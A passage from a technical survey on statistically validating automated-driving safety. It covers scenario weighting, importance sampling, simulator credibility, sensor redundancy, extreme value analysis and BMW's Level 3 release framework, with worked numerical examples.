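More test driving reduces the uncertainty in the rates but not in the shares, because the shares are a forecast of how customers will drive. Zhao and colleagues list estimating this distribution as an open problem, since new roads and roadworks keep changing it. Starting sales in Norway, where the winter sun stays low all day, would also change it. The developer can calculate the total for the worst plausible mix, or exclude low sun from the ODD, which would make the rate over the remaining driving 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

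Once the shares are known, the test fleet does not have to drive in the same proportions as customers. The standard error is smallest if the distance driven in each condition is proportional to that condition's share times the square root of its rate. In the example, the fleet would drive 24% of its kilometres in low sun and would reach the same precision with 45% less driving than on a representative route.

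ISO 21448 permits developers to select test routes by how critical they are, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that had quantified how much this reduces the testing required. A real route differs from ordinary driving in many ways besides sun and rain. If a tester also favours roads where failures have occurred without knowing what caused them, the correction for route selection is unreliable. Leaving out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive does not create this problem.

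### From recorded traffic to a simulated rate

Low sun is common enough to test on the road, but developers use simulation for many dangerous situations that are rarer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argued that formally proving a car correct was infeasible because nobody can define "correct" for every case, such as when a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it. It proposed instead estimating the probability that a safety measure, such as the time to collision, falls below a threshold in standard traffic.

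Betschinske and colleagues summarise a procedure for turning such simulations into a rate:

1. Divide the ODD into scenario classes, such as "another car cuts in", and describe each by parameters, here the gap and the difference in speed.
2. Count in recorded driving how often each class occurs, and estimate how its parameters are distributed.
3. Simulate the system in concrete scenarios, each with fixed values for the parameters.
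4. Multiply the share of simulations that end in the undesired event by the frequency of the class, and add up all classes.

Suppose a cut-in occurs every 10 km and the car brakes hard unnecessarily in 30 of a million simulated cut-ins. Cut-ins then contribute 3 × 10⁻⁶ unnecessary hard-braking events per km, or 30% of a limit of 10⁻⁵ per km. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* estimates how often scenarios such as cut-ins occur from data that vehicles upload continuously over many kilometres of driving. It also extends the sum over scenario classes from events to harm.

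The recordings contain thousands of harmless cut-ins and perhaps a handful of very close ones, so the fitted distribution is least reliable for the dangerous cases, where precision matters most. Testers who simulate only a grid of values also assume that the car behaves similarly between neighbouring points. Betschinske and colleagues report that this assumption does not always hold, and that a survey of the field found no method of ensuring it. The original procedure also does not establish whether the list of classes is complete, a question left to further research.

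### Importance sampling

Drawing scenarios at their natural frequency wastes most of the computing time. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of one in 1,000 to within 1% takes ten million simulations. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often and giving each a correspondingly lower weight:

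P(event) ≈ (1/n) × sum over n simulations of [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of scenario x in traffic, q(x) is the probability that the tester draws it, and I(x) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not.

Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 is very close, and that the car collides in 10% of these and in no others. The true probability of a collision is then 10⁻⁴ per cut-in, and 10,000 natural simulations would produce one collision on average. If the tester makes half of the simulated cut-ins very close, there will be about 500 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴. Its standard error is 4%, compared with 100% for natural sampling, which would need about five million simulations to match it.

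The method works only if q(x) is above zero wherever the event can happen. Suppose that motorcycles make 2% of cut-ins and the automated car hits one in 100 of them at any distance, but the tester simulates only cut-ins by cars. The true probability is then about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate stays at 10⁻⁴, still with a standard error of 4%, and more simulations will not correct it.

Drawing some scenarios at their natural frequency is a partial safeguard. If 1,000 of the 10,000 simulations are drawn this way, about 20 will include a motorcycle, and there is an 82% chance that none of those 20 ends in a collision. If one does, its weight will be so large that the estimate jumps. The standard error can therefore be small even when the tester has missed a whole group of dangerous scenarios.

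According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), automated searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. A tester who builds the sampling distribution q(x) around the failures they find will therefore leave the same gaps. The paper proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples, which is useful because the usual standard error is reliable only for large samples.

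### Sampled scenarios or whole recorded trips

In their guidance on the EU's approval rules, Ciuffo and colleagues describe two ways for a manufacturer to estimate residual risk by simulation. The manufacturer can sample scenarios as above and weight them by frequency, using statistical models of the system's limitations, such as increased sensor noise. Alternatively, it can run a particular version of the software on complete logs of earlier test drives and count the collisions that version would have had.

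| | Sampled scenarios | Recorded trips |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the frequencies | Weights estimated from traffic data | The mix of driving in the logs |
| Rare dangerous cases | As many as the tester wants | Only those that occurred |
| Scenarios nobody has listed | Missing | Included if they occurred |
| Other road users | Can react to the car | Repeat their recorded movements unless the tester replaces them with models |

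At a rate of 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ per km, a million kilometres of logs will contain about eight unjustified brakings. Replaying the logs can show that the new software would have braked, but not how the driver behind would have responded, because that braking did not happen on the original trip. Logs from a route with too little low sun need the same reweighting as any other road test.

Hardware changes limit replay further. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a sensor with a different resolution or mounting position records different data, so old logs can replace new driving only if just the software has changed. In 2021 a company announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but the researchers found no published details of how it works.

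Ciuffo and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A filter picks out moments in the replay when the car almost violated a pass criterion, and the tester then simulates many variations of those moments. Ciuffo and colleagues also warn that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions. In the example at the start, adding the three rates without their weights would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per km, fourteen times the correct total.

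### What makes a simulator credible

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on the error it is supposed to reveal. Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail in models of radar and laser scanners:

- **Low:** the driving software receives a list of the objects that are really there, perhaps without those that are hidden or out of range.
- **Medium:** the model adds missed and false detections with set probabilities, and effects of weather and material.
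- **High:** the model calculates the physical signal, and the perception software processes it as it would on the road.

The same distinction applies to cameras. A low-detail simulator will never make a car brake for a bridge's shadow, because the shadow is not on the list of objects. A medium-detail one produces such errors as often as its programmer specified. Only a high-detail simulator could show how often the network makes them, and only if it renders shadows as the camera would record them. Ciuffo and colleagues want manufacturers to use the most detailed models where perception is critical.

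They treat comparison with the real world as one part of credibility. The manufacturer should also document where the input data came from, who built and ran the simulator, what changed between versions, and how sensitive the results are to uncertain parameters. It must state the range of conditions under which it compared the simulator with reality and how far beyond that range it uses the simulator. The comparison scenarios should differ from those used to tune the simulator, because a model naturally agrees with data it was fitted to.

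Some of the statistical tests in the guidance assume that the simulator is accurate and check whether the data contradict this. A few real measurements will rarely reveal a contradiction, so passing such a test means little unless there are enough data to detect a relevant error.

Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a measured failure rate into three parts: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the road data, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first. If a simulator underestimates the low-sun failure rate in the earlier example by half, more simulations will bring the estimated total closer to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 8.1 × 10⁻⁶.

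One proposal is to accept a simulator if its estimate of the rate is within a chosen tolerance of the road estimate, with a chosen confidence. In the example given, the road test has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios (3.4%) and the simulator has 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). For a tolerance of two percentage points, the calculated confidence is 83%, below the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulations raises it to only 91%. The simulator passes after its developers improve it, when it gives 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%). On 50,000 scenarios, the improved simulator gives a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

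That interval is for the rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a rate on the road between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and the extra simulations do not change that range. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weakest for rare failures. A small road sample will usually contain none, so it will agree with a simulator that wrongly produces none. They conclude that a developer also needs evidence about the physical models and how carefully the simulator was built, but they leave how to combine this evidence with test results to future work.

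### When to stop testing scenarios

In many scenario tests, the tester works through a catalogue of difficult situations, fixes what goes wrong and reports how much of the catalogue the car has completed. Zhao and colleagues object that such a programme has no statistical stopping rule. There are too many combinations of parameters to test them all, and the boundaries between test cases are partly arbitrary. Even at 100% coverage the residual risk remains unknown, because coverage does not estimate the rate at which the car will fail in traffic.

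The number of faults found is no better a measure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 of them prevents one failure every 50 years, whereas fixing a single 5-year bug prevents one every 5 years. A search for unusual scenarios may find mostly 5,000-year bugs, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures in ordinary driving.

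Scenario testing is still better than ordinary driving in some cases. Zhao and colleagues compare the two for a car with one fault that occurs in only one class of scenario. If the tester divides the tests equally among n classes, scenario testing is more likely to find the fault when that class makes up less than 1/n of traffic. The following example uses 10,000 tests and 100 classes.

| Share of traffic in the faulty class | Failures per encounter in that class | Failures per scenario in traffic | Chance that random tests find the fault | Chance that equal tests per class find it |
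|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86% | 18% |

The fault in the lower row causes ten times as many failures in traffic, and the scenario test will probably miss it.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes choosing tests more deliberately, by dividing recordings into groups such as night scenes or small pedestrians and ranking the groups by severity, exposure, detectability and the danger that good average results will create too much trust. It also requires testers to report gaps in their coverage. This helps them spend a limited budget sensibly, but the pass rate on the selected cases is not the pass rate in traffic, because exposure is only one of the four factors used to rank them.

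Scenario testing can in principle provide the risk estimate that is missing in practice. Zhao and colleagues note that it can yield a failure rate if the tester knows how often each class of scenario occurs and how cases are distributed within it. The tester could then stop testing once the upper bound on the total failure rate falls below the limit. Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed coverage thresholds, and they consider it unproven that scenario testing reduces the overall effort in industrial use.

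### The Michigan driving test

Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed an assessment with one part for competence and another for the crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) called the competence part the Driver Licensing Test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) renamed it the Behavioral Competency Test and added a confidence level.

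The test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and sorted possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out trivial cases and unavoidable collisions, and chose more of the remaining cases from the riskier part of the range. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

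They tried the test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed six of the 14 skills in 2025 and again in the results published in October 2026 by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, but not the same six:

| Skill | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car, stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing, passing a stopped vehicle, obeying a traffic light | Pass | Pass |
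| Responding to a cut-in | Fail (14 of 46 cases) | Pass (36 cases) |
| Responding to a car drifting over from the next lane | Fail (7 of 46 cases) | Pass (36 cases) |
| Turning left across traffic | Pass (53 cases) | Fail (collisions in 2.6% of runs) |
| Merging into a roundabout | Pass (40 cases) | Fail (collisions in 6.7% of runs) |

The system failed the other six both times. The number of cases changed for several skills, as did the method of choosing them, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the software had changed. A pass or fail result also doesn't show the size of the problem. In 2026 the system failed both the left turn, where 2.6% of runs ended in a collision, and the response to a pedestrian crossing outside a marked crosswalk, where 79% did.

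The 95% confidence level in the 2026 version means that the calculated chance of a hidden failure, averaged over the range covered, is below 5%. It is not a rate in traffic. The method assumes that a car that passes one case will probably also pass similar ones, over a narrower range for riskier cases, and it chooses enough cases to bring the calculated chance below 5%. Liu and colleagues state that in this part they neither select cases purely by how often they occur nor use importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. The result also depends on the assumption about similar cases, which in the cut-in example is that a passed case rules out any hidden failure in its neighbourhood.

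If the 36 passes came from independent cut-ins drawn at random from traffic, the tester could be 95% confident only that the car collides in fewer than 8% of cut-ins. At one cut-in every 10 km, that would allow a collision every 125 km. The test is good at identifying cars that lack a basic skill, which is also the purpose of a human driving test.

The crash rate comes from the other part, the Driving Intelligence Test. The car drives laps of a simulated town while importance sampling makes the surrounding drivers behave dangerously more often than in real traffic. After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware.Universe was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 535 km. This is about 1,000 times the human rate. During the laps, the car also got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle was in a particular position, and the developers then fixed the fault that caused this.

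Liu and colleagues support the realism of the simulation by comparing its crash rate for human drivers, 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, with the real rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. The method adjusts the simulated drivers' errors until the crashes match real statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The method also chooses which manoeuvres to make more frequent by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test, so it may not increase the frequency of situations where the car fails but a human would not.

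More importantly for learned functions, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the software the true positions of all objects. The estimated rate therefore excludes crashes caused by perception errors, such as missing a pedestrian or misreading a shadow. This hardly matters for a system that already crashes every 535 km, but including those errors could push a system that seemed to meet its limit over it.

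They also tested a Tesla with its own cameras on a track, where it passed all ten cases from two skills. Outsiders can therefore run the competence test on a commercial car, but ten cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### Conditions nobody has listed

The weighted sum leaves out any condition that nobody has thought of. A developer cannot estimate the car's failure rate in such conditions but can estimate how common they are, using the same reasoning as for the event-free distance. If a million independent recordings contain no scenario of a certain kind, the developer can be 95% confident that such scenarios occur in fewer than three in a million recordings.

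*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) extends this to a whole catalogue. It treats the problem like working out how many packets of picture cards it takes to get every card at least once. It adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to calculate how many recordings a developer needs to be confident that no category above that frequency is missing.

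If 10,000 unlisted kinds of scenario each make up one in ten million scenarios, each is far below the threshold, but together they make up one in 1,000. I. J. Good's 1953 method, which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates this total share by dividing the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of recordings. If 40 categories appear once each in a million recordings, about 40 in a million future scenarios will be of a kind not yet seen. At one scenario per kilometre, a car that brakes without cause in a quarter of these unseen kinds of scenario would reach the limit of 10⁻⁵ per km on them alone.

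All these calculations assume that the recordings are representative and that somebody would recognise a new category. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a poor data collection strategy may never reach full coverage, however long it runs. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found no automated generator that models the real world completely, and no objective line between known and unknown scenarios, since each manufacturer or test organisation may have its own database. If a catalogue sorts traffic by vehicle movements, a mirror-polished tanker falls under "following a lorry", and the developer counts it as a known scenario even though the camera network was never trained on anything like it.

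Test driving on representative roads encounters unlisted scenarios at their natural frequency, so the Poisson test includes the events they cause even if nobody has identified the scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues give another reason to expect some dependence on road testing to remain: checking a scenario catalogue's coverage requires road data. But a scenario that occurs once in 10 million km has a 97% chance of not occurring in a 300,000 km test.

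## Inferring rare failures from frequent events and component data

A fleet may drive 300,000 km without recording any unjustified braking, but it will record other events often enough to count them: objects in the lane, false alarms that the software discards, objects that one sensor misses and the others detect, and close calls. To infer the rate of a rare failure from these events, a developer has to justify the link between the events and the failure.

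### Splitting a failure into trigger and response

A car can only hit an object in its lane if there is one. Annex C.6 of ISO 21448 uses this to split the expected rate of a hazardous behaviour, E[HB], into two factors:

E[HB] = P(HB | trigger) × E[trigger]

E[trigger] is the number of times the triggering condition occurs per kilometre, and P(HB | trigger) is the probability that the system then behaves hazardously. This formula relates hazardous behaviour to its causes, whereas the formula for deriving event limits relates it to the injuries that result.

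The method comes from Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. In their simplified model, a car drives at constant speed along a single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear. The perception system estimates the distance to the next object many times a second, and the car brakes fully as soon as one estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the system has several chances to react in time. The car hits the object only if the estimate is too long on every one of those chances.

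Suppose the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km, and the last useful estimate is too long in fewer than one approach in 1,000. The car then has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per km. Each of the two bounds comes from a sample and could be wrong. If the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 5%, so the developer can have 95% confidence in the product. The two allowances, α₁ and α₂, can be added even if the samples are related. If the samples are independent, the limit is slightly lower (α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂).

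Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the errors in successive estimates coincide completely, so additional estimates do not lower the calculated probability of failure. If five estimates each failed independently in one approach in 1,000, all five would fail together in one approach in 10¹⁵. But successive images show almost the same scene, and a network that overlooks a grey mattress in one will probably overlook it in the next.

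To prove that a car is unsafe, one can assume that its errors in successive images are independent. If each of five estimates is too long half the time, and the car hits an object only when all five are too long, it hits one object in 32. With one object per 100 km, that is a collision every 3,200 km. The real car would do even worse, because errors in successive images tend to coincide.

A tester who examines only images from moments when the system reports a nearby object will never see the objects it missed, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues rule out selecting images in any way that depends on what the sensors detected.

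### When the split saves driving

Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate how much data a developer would need to show, with 90% confidence, that a car has at most one collision per million km. They assume that the car meets one object per 2,000 km and fails in one approach in 2,000. The developer would need 15,922 approaches for an 80% chance of proving that the failure rate is low enough, and 26,498 km of observed road for the same chance with the encounter rate. Testing the collision rate directly would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

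This apparent reduction of almost 99% depends on where the approaches come from. A car that meets an object every 2,000 km would have to drive 32 million km on ordinary roads to collect 15,922 of them. The split saves driving only if the developer can stage the approaches on a track or in a laboratory, with objects that resemble those on real roads. The developer also needs data on how often the trigger occurs. Road authorities may have records of lost cargo, but nobody counts sharp-edged shadows or mirror-polished tankers.

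Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar split for unjustified braking. An emergency braking system continually predicts whether the car is about to hit something. Some of these predictions are false, and the decision logic brakes for only some of the false ones. Counting false collision predictions is quicker than counting unjustified brakings, and their limit follows from the limit for braking:

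limit for false predictions = limit for unjustified braking / upper bound for P(braking | false prediction)

Suppose the limit is one unjustified braking per 100,000 km, and the developer runs the new software on recordings from an older model. The software brakes in 11 of 1,000 false predictions, so the true share of false predictions that cause braking is below 2% with 97.5% confidence. The limit for false predictions is then 10⁻⁵ / 0.02 per km, or one per 2,000 km. If the car makes one false prediction per 4,000 km, it has about an 80% chance of passing a 49,500 km test that allows up to 15 of them. A direct test of unjustified braking that gives the same car a similar chance of passing takes 775,000 km and allows up to three brakings. Both methods provide 95% confidence overall that the car meets the braking limit.

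Without the old recordings, the advantage disappears, because the car would take 4 million km to make 1,000 false predictions. Betschinske and colleagues cite simulations in which estimating the response probability from the road test also required additional driving. With old recordings, the developer has to show that the older model's false predictions resemble the new one's. If the new camera's phantom objects last longer and the software brakes for 5% of them, a car exactly at the limit for false predictions would brake without cause once per 40,000 km. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct for such differences.

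A single response probability also leaves out time. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models hazards as having a duration. The perception system may detect a hazard at once, detect it late or overlook it, and an overlooked hazard may resolve itself, for instance because the car in front accelerates again. The simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, is driving faster than 15 m/s and has to brake. Popov and colleagues used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car changes state. An automated car that keeps a longer distance from the car in front would have to brake less often, so its developer would have to estimate these frequencies again.

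### Three sensors and a vote

Splitting a system by its components can save far more data than splitting an event. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a camera, a radar and a laser scanner look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. With the cautious estimate that gave the perfect sensor a miss probability of 1 in 1,002, the other two get 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

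p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, the developer would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The design and the assumption of independence reduce the amount of data needed by a factor of 100.

The estimate is an average over the possible miss probabilities, not an upper bound. For 95% confidence, a developer has to use an upper bound for each sensor, which raises the combined probability to about 10⁻⁴. Testing the whole car to that level would take 30,000 encounters, 30 times as many as testing at the sensor level.

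The voting rule also affects unjustified braking. Annex C.6 covers the case in which only one channel has to work. If any one of the three sensors could trigger the brakes, the car would miss only six pedestrians in a billion, but it would also brake for every phantom object that a single sensor reports. Requiring two votes prevents one sensor's error, whether a miss or a phantom, from determining whether the car brakes.

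### When sensors fail together

Suppose that dense spray behind a lorry blinds two of the sensors at once in one of 10,000 encounters. The combined failure probability rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and spray accounts for 90% of the failures. Halving every sensor's own miss rate would then reduce the total by only 7%.

The original test would probably have missed the problem, since 1,000 encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case. Showing with 95% confidence that joint failures occur in fewer than one encounter in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters without a joint failure, exactly as many as testing the whole car to that limit. Proving independence from test data would therefore eliminate the reduction in testing, so the argument for independence has to come mainly from engineering.

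Werling and colleagues use sensors based on three different physical principles and train each sensor's neural network on separate data. They also check the training tools, since a mistake there could affect all three networks. They acknowledge that these measures reduce shared causes of failure but do not eliminate them. For example, radar and laser scanners can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Dependence can also extend beyond the sensors, since rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens its stopping distance.

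If the developer knows the shared cause, they can divide the data by it and estimate the miss probabilities separately, for example with and without spray. For unidentified causes, the developer can use a statistical model of dependent errors. Betschinske and colleagues describe two models that Berk and his co-authors applied to redundant sensors. The binomial model assumes independent errors. In the beta-binomial model, the miss probability varies from one encounter to the next but is the same for all sensors within an encounter, so the sensors tend to fail together when conditions are bad.

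The next table applies these models to three sensors that each miss two pedestrians in 1,000, with two votes needed for braking.

| Correlation between the sensors' errors | Probability that the car misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0 (binomial model) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the table, a correlation of 0.01, which most statisticians would call negligible, makes the system six times as likely to fail. At a correlation of 0.1, three sensors are only about four times as good as one. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, found that developers can feasibly demonstrate the reliability of redundant sensors by test driving if the errors are weakly dependent, though the table shows that the dependence must be very weak. They call their result an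 initial estimate of the driving required that does not capture the full complexity of the problem.

### From near-collisions to collisions

Extreme value analysis places near-collisions and collisions on the same scale of danger, with collisions at the far end. The developer chooses a measure of danger, records how often and how far it exceeds a high threshold, and extrapolates to estimate how often it would reach the value at which a collision happens. Hydrologists use the same method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

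One such measure is the brake threat number, the deceleration a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking it can achieve. At 0.5 the driver has to brake half as hard as possible, and above 1 braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. If the threshold u is high enough, the values above it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ, which describes how far the values typically exceed the threshold, and a shape ξ, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer:

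collision rate = rate of exceeding u × [1 + ξ × (1 − u) / σ]^(−1/ξ)

For ξ = 0, the second factor becomes e^(−(1 − u)/σ).

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 km without a collision and exceeds a threat number of 0.5 on 200 occasions, with a scale of 0.05. The estimate then depends on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Estimated distance between collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 520 million km |
| 0 | 11 million km |
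| 0.05 | 1.7 million km |

With 200 observations, the standard error of the shape is about 0.07, so the data cannot distinguish between these rows. At a shape of −0.1, the fitted curve ends at exactly 1, which would mean that collisions never happen. The extrapolation here runs from events every 500 km to events millions of kilometres apart, and a developer should report the whole range. The method is much more precise over shorter extrapolations.

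Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016) compared a measure based on the collision itself with one based on the point at which a collision becomes inevitable, and found the second more robust. Their *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) tests the method on 250,000 km of field data and reports estimates that are reasonable in relation to crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Åsljung's thesis from the same year, *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, adds that several automatic ways of fitting the curve all work well, but some give more weight to the most extreme data and can lead to different conclusions.

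In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) apply the method to field data from Volvo cars. They choose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once and give the mean time between failures with confidence intervals.

The main assumption is that near-collisions and collisions arise in the same way. This is plausible for people following another car, who have a near-collision if they brake late and a collision if they brake even later. Betschinske and colleagues describe the data in the studies by Åsljung and his co-authors as naturalistic driving, so the good agreement with crash statistics supports the method for human drivers. A learned function can fail differently. For example, a network that does not recognise an overturned lorry will drive into it at full speed without braking. If the car otherwise keeps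 generous distances, its record will contain few near-collisions, and the extrapolation will give a very low collision rate that leaves out such collisions.

For unjustified braking, the developer can use the software's internal signals to measure how close the system came to intervening. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters, 2024) proposes such a measure and uses it to extrapolate from wrongful near-interventions to wrongful braking. This fits a learned function better, because a phantom object that almost triggers the brakes may well have the same cause as one that does. But an outside tester would need access to those internal signals to apply the method.

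Simulation can avoid the extrapolation. In subset simulation, the tester first runs ordinary scenarios, keeps the most dangerous tenth, generates variations of those, and repeats the selection. After six rounds, the remaining cases represent one in a million of the original scenarios. With 1,000 runs per round, this takes 6,000 simulations, whereas a million ordinary ones would contain only one such case on average. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) found that the measure of danger used to guide the search significantly affects the precision of the result. If the measure ranks a harmless scenario above one that is about to go wrong, the search moves away from the failures.

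### BMW's framework from scenario to injury rate

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Werling and colleagues combined component data, staged tests and simulation to support its release and approval. Their published numbers are illustrative, and they warn that they sacrificed realism to explain the method. The example therefore shows how BMW reasons, but not how safe the car is.

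When a car is stopped between two lanes, the system may fail to react in at most one of two million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about two million successful encounters, which is impossible on the road because the situation is rare, and impractical on a track. The design therefore uses three sensor channels and a two-out-of-three vote. A separate channel that combines all the sensors handles normal, comfortable driving, and the vote takes over only if that channel does not react sufficiently.

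The next step is to define what can vary. Werling and colleagues use the distance at which each channel detects the stopped car, rather than only whether it detects the car in time. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs 20 m to stop. If it starts braking 15 m before the obstacle, it hits it at 30 km/h, and if it starts at 10 m, at 42 km/h. A pass/fail measure would count both the same as a collision without braking.

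Experts list the factors that might affect the detection distance: the sideways offset of the stopped car, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. In the example, a team first changes one factor at a time over 100 track runs and concludes that offset and speed matter. It then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each. From these 96 runs, the team finds that angle also matters, and the confidence intervals are about a third narrower.

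The results come from a formula that Werling and colleagues chose, so we can see why the first plan missed the angle's effect. In the formula, the angle has no effect at low speed and a strong effect at high speed, but the first plan changed the angle only at low speed. A developer who tests rain only by day and darkness only in dry weather can miss a combined effect in the same way.

The engineers fit distributions to data from customers' cars, which show how often each combination of offset, angle and speed occurs in traffic. Stopped cars that are further into the lane tend to have a larger offset, with a correlation of 0.24, and the engineers preserve such relationships when they generate artificial scenarios. The example uses a Gaussian copula, a standard way of linking several distributions. It can underestimate how often extreme values coincide, which is a weakness if the dangerous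 cases are those in which all the values are extreme at once.

The team then stages the scenario 1,000 times on a track, with conditions drawn from these distributions. The sensors fail to detect the car 0, 1 and 2 times, respectively. When they detect it, a regression model predicts the detection distance from the influences. In the published example, the influences explain about half of the variation in that distance, and the simulation treats the rest as random. Werling and colleagues insist that the data for this step be separate from the development data, and recommend restricting the developers' access to it.

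For each encounter, the simulation draws a set of conditions, a detection distance for each sensor and a braking error. The car starts to brake when a second sensor requests it. The simulation then calculates the impact speed and uses accident data to estimate the probability of injury. Over 100,000 simulated encounters, the probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% interval of ± 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour. The human rate in the example is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour across all scenarios, so the rate for this one scenario is more than seven times as high.

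If the sensors miss the car independently, at least two of them miss it completely in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Even if all of these encounters caused severe injuries, they would account for only a fifth of the total. Most of the harm must come from braking that starts too late, which a test counting only complete misses would not have recorded. The interval covers only sampling error in the simulation, not shared causes that the engineers overlooked.

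A sensitivity analysis shows that speed affects the result most, because a faster car detects the obstacle later and needs more room to stop. More accurate brake control would achieve little. Werling and colleagues reject two remedies. Letting the sensors react without waiting for several consistent readings would lead to more unjustified braking, and lowering the maximum speed would make the system unavailable too often. In the data from customers' cars, drivers stop between lanes because the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it. They set this limit so that the total risk stays within the budget.

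The engineers repeat these steps for every hazardous scenario until the sum of the risks meets the acceptance criterion. Werling and colleagues report that the estimate generally falls during development but sometimes rises when measured data replace an assumption. The simulated rate excludes programming errors and hardware faults, which they handle separately, mostly through the methods of ISO 26262. It also excludes scenarios that nobody identified. They know of no method that guarantees a complete list of scenarios, so they use systematic searches and field data to make omissions less likely.

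The framework is the most complete published account of how a manufacturer derived an injury rate from component tests for an approved Level 3 system. Its main strength is that engineers can examine each assumption separately, which is impossible with a mileage figure. But outsiders cannot check the assumptions for the real car because BMW has not published the real inputs.

### Ten ways to reduce road testing

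Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, which funded the work, reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance that a road test requires. They rated each on four criteria:

- **Quantifiable:** whether the developer can calculate how much testing the approach saves.
- **Valid:** whether its assumptions are sound, so that the saving doesn't introduce hidden errors.
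- **Ready:** whether the necessary data, proofs and methods exist.
- **Black box:** whether a tester can use it without knowing how the system works inside.

In the table, + is the best rating, 0 is neutral and − is the worst. Two signs indicate a range that depends on how the developer applies the approach.

| Approach | Quantifiable | Valid | Ready | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working back from harm to behaviour | + | 0 to + | + | + |
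| Splitting behaviour into trigger and response | + | 0 to + | 0 to + | − to + |
| Redundant channels | + | 0 | + | − |
| Accepting less certainty | + | − | + | + |
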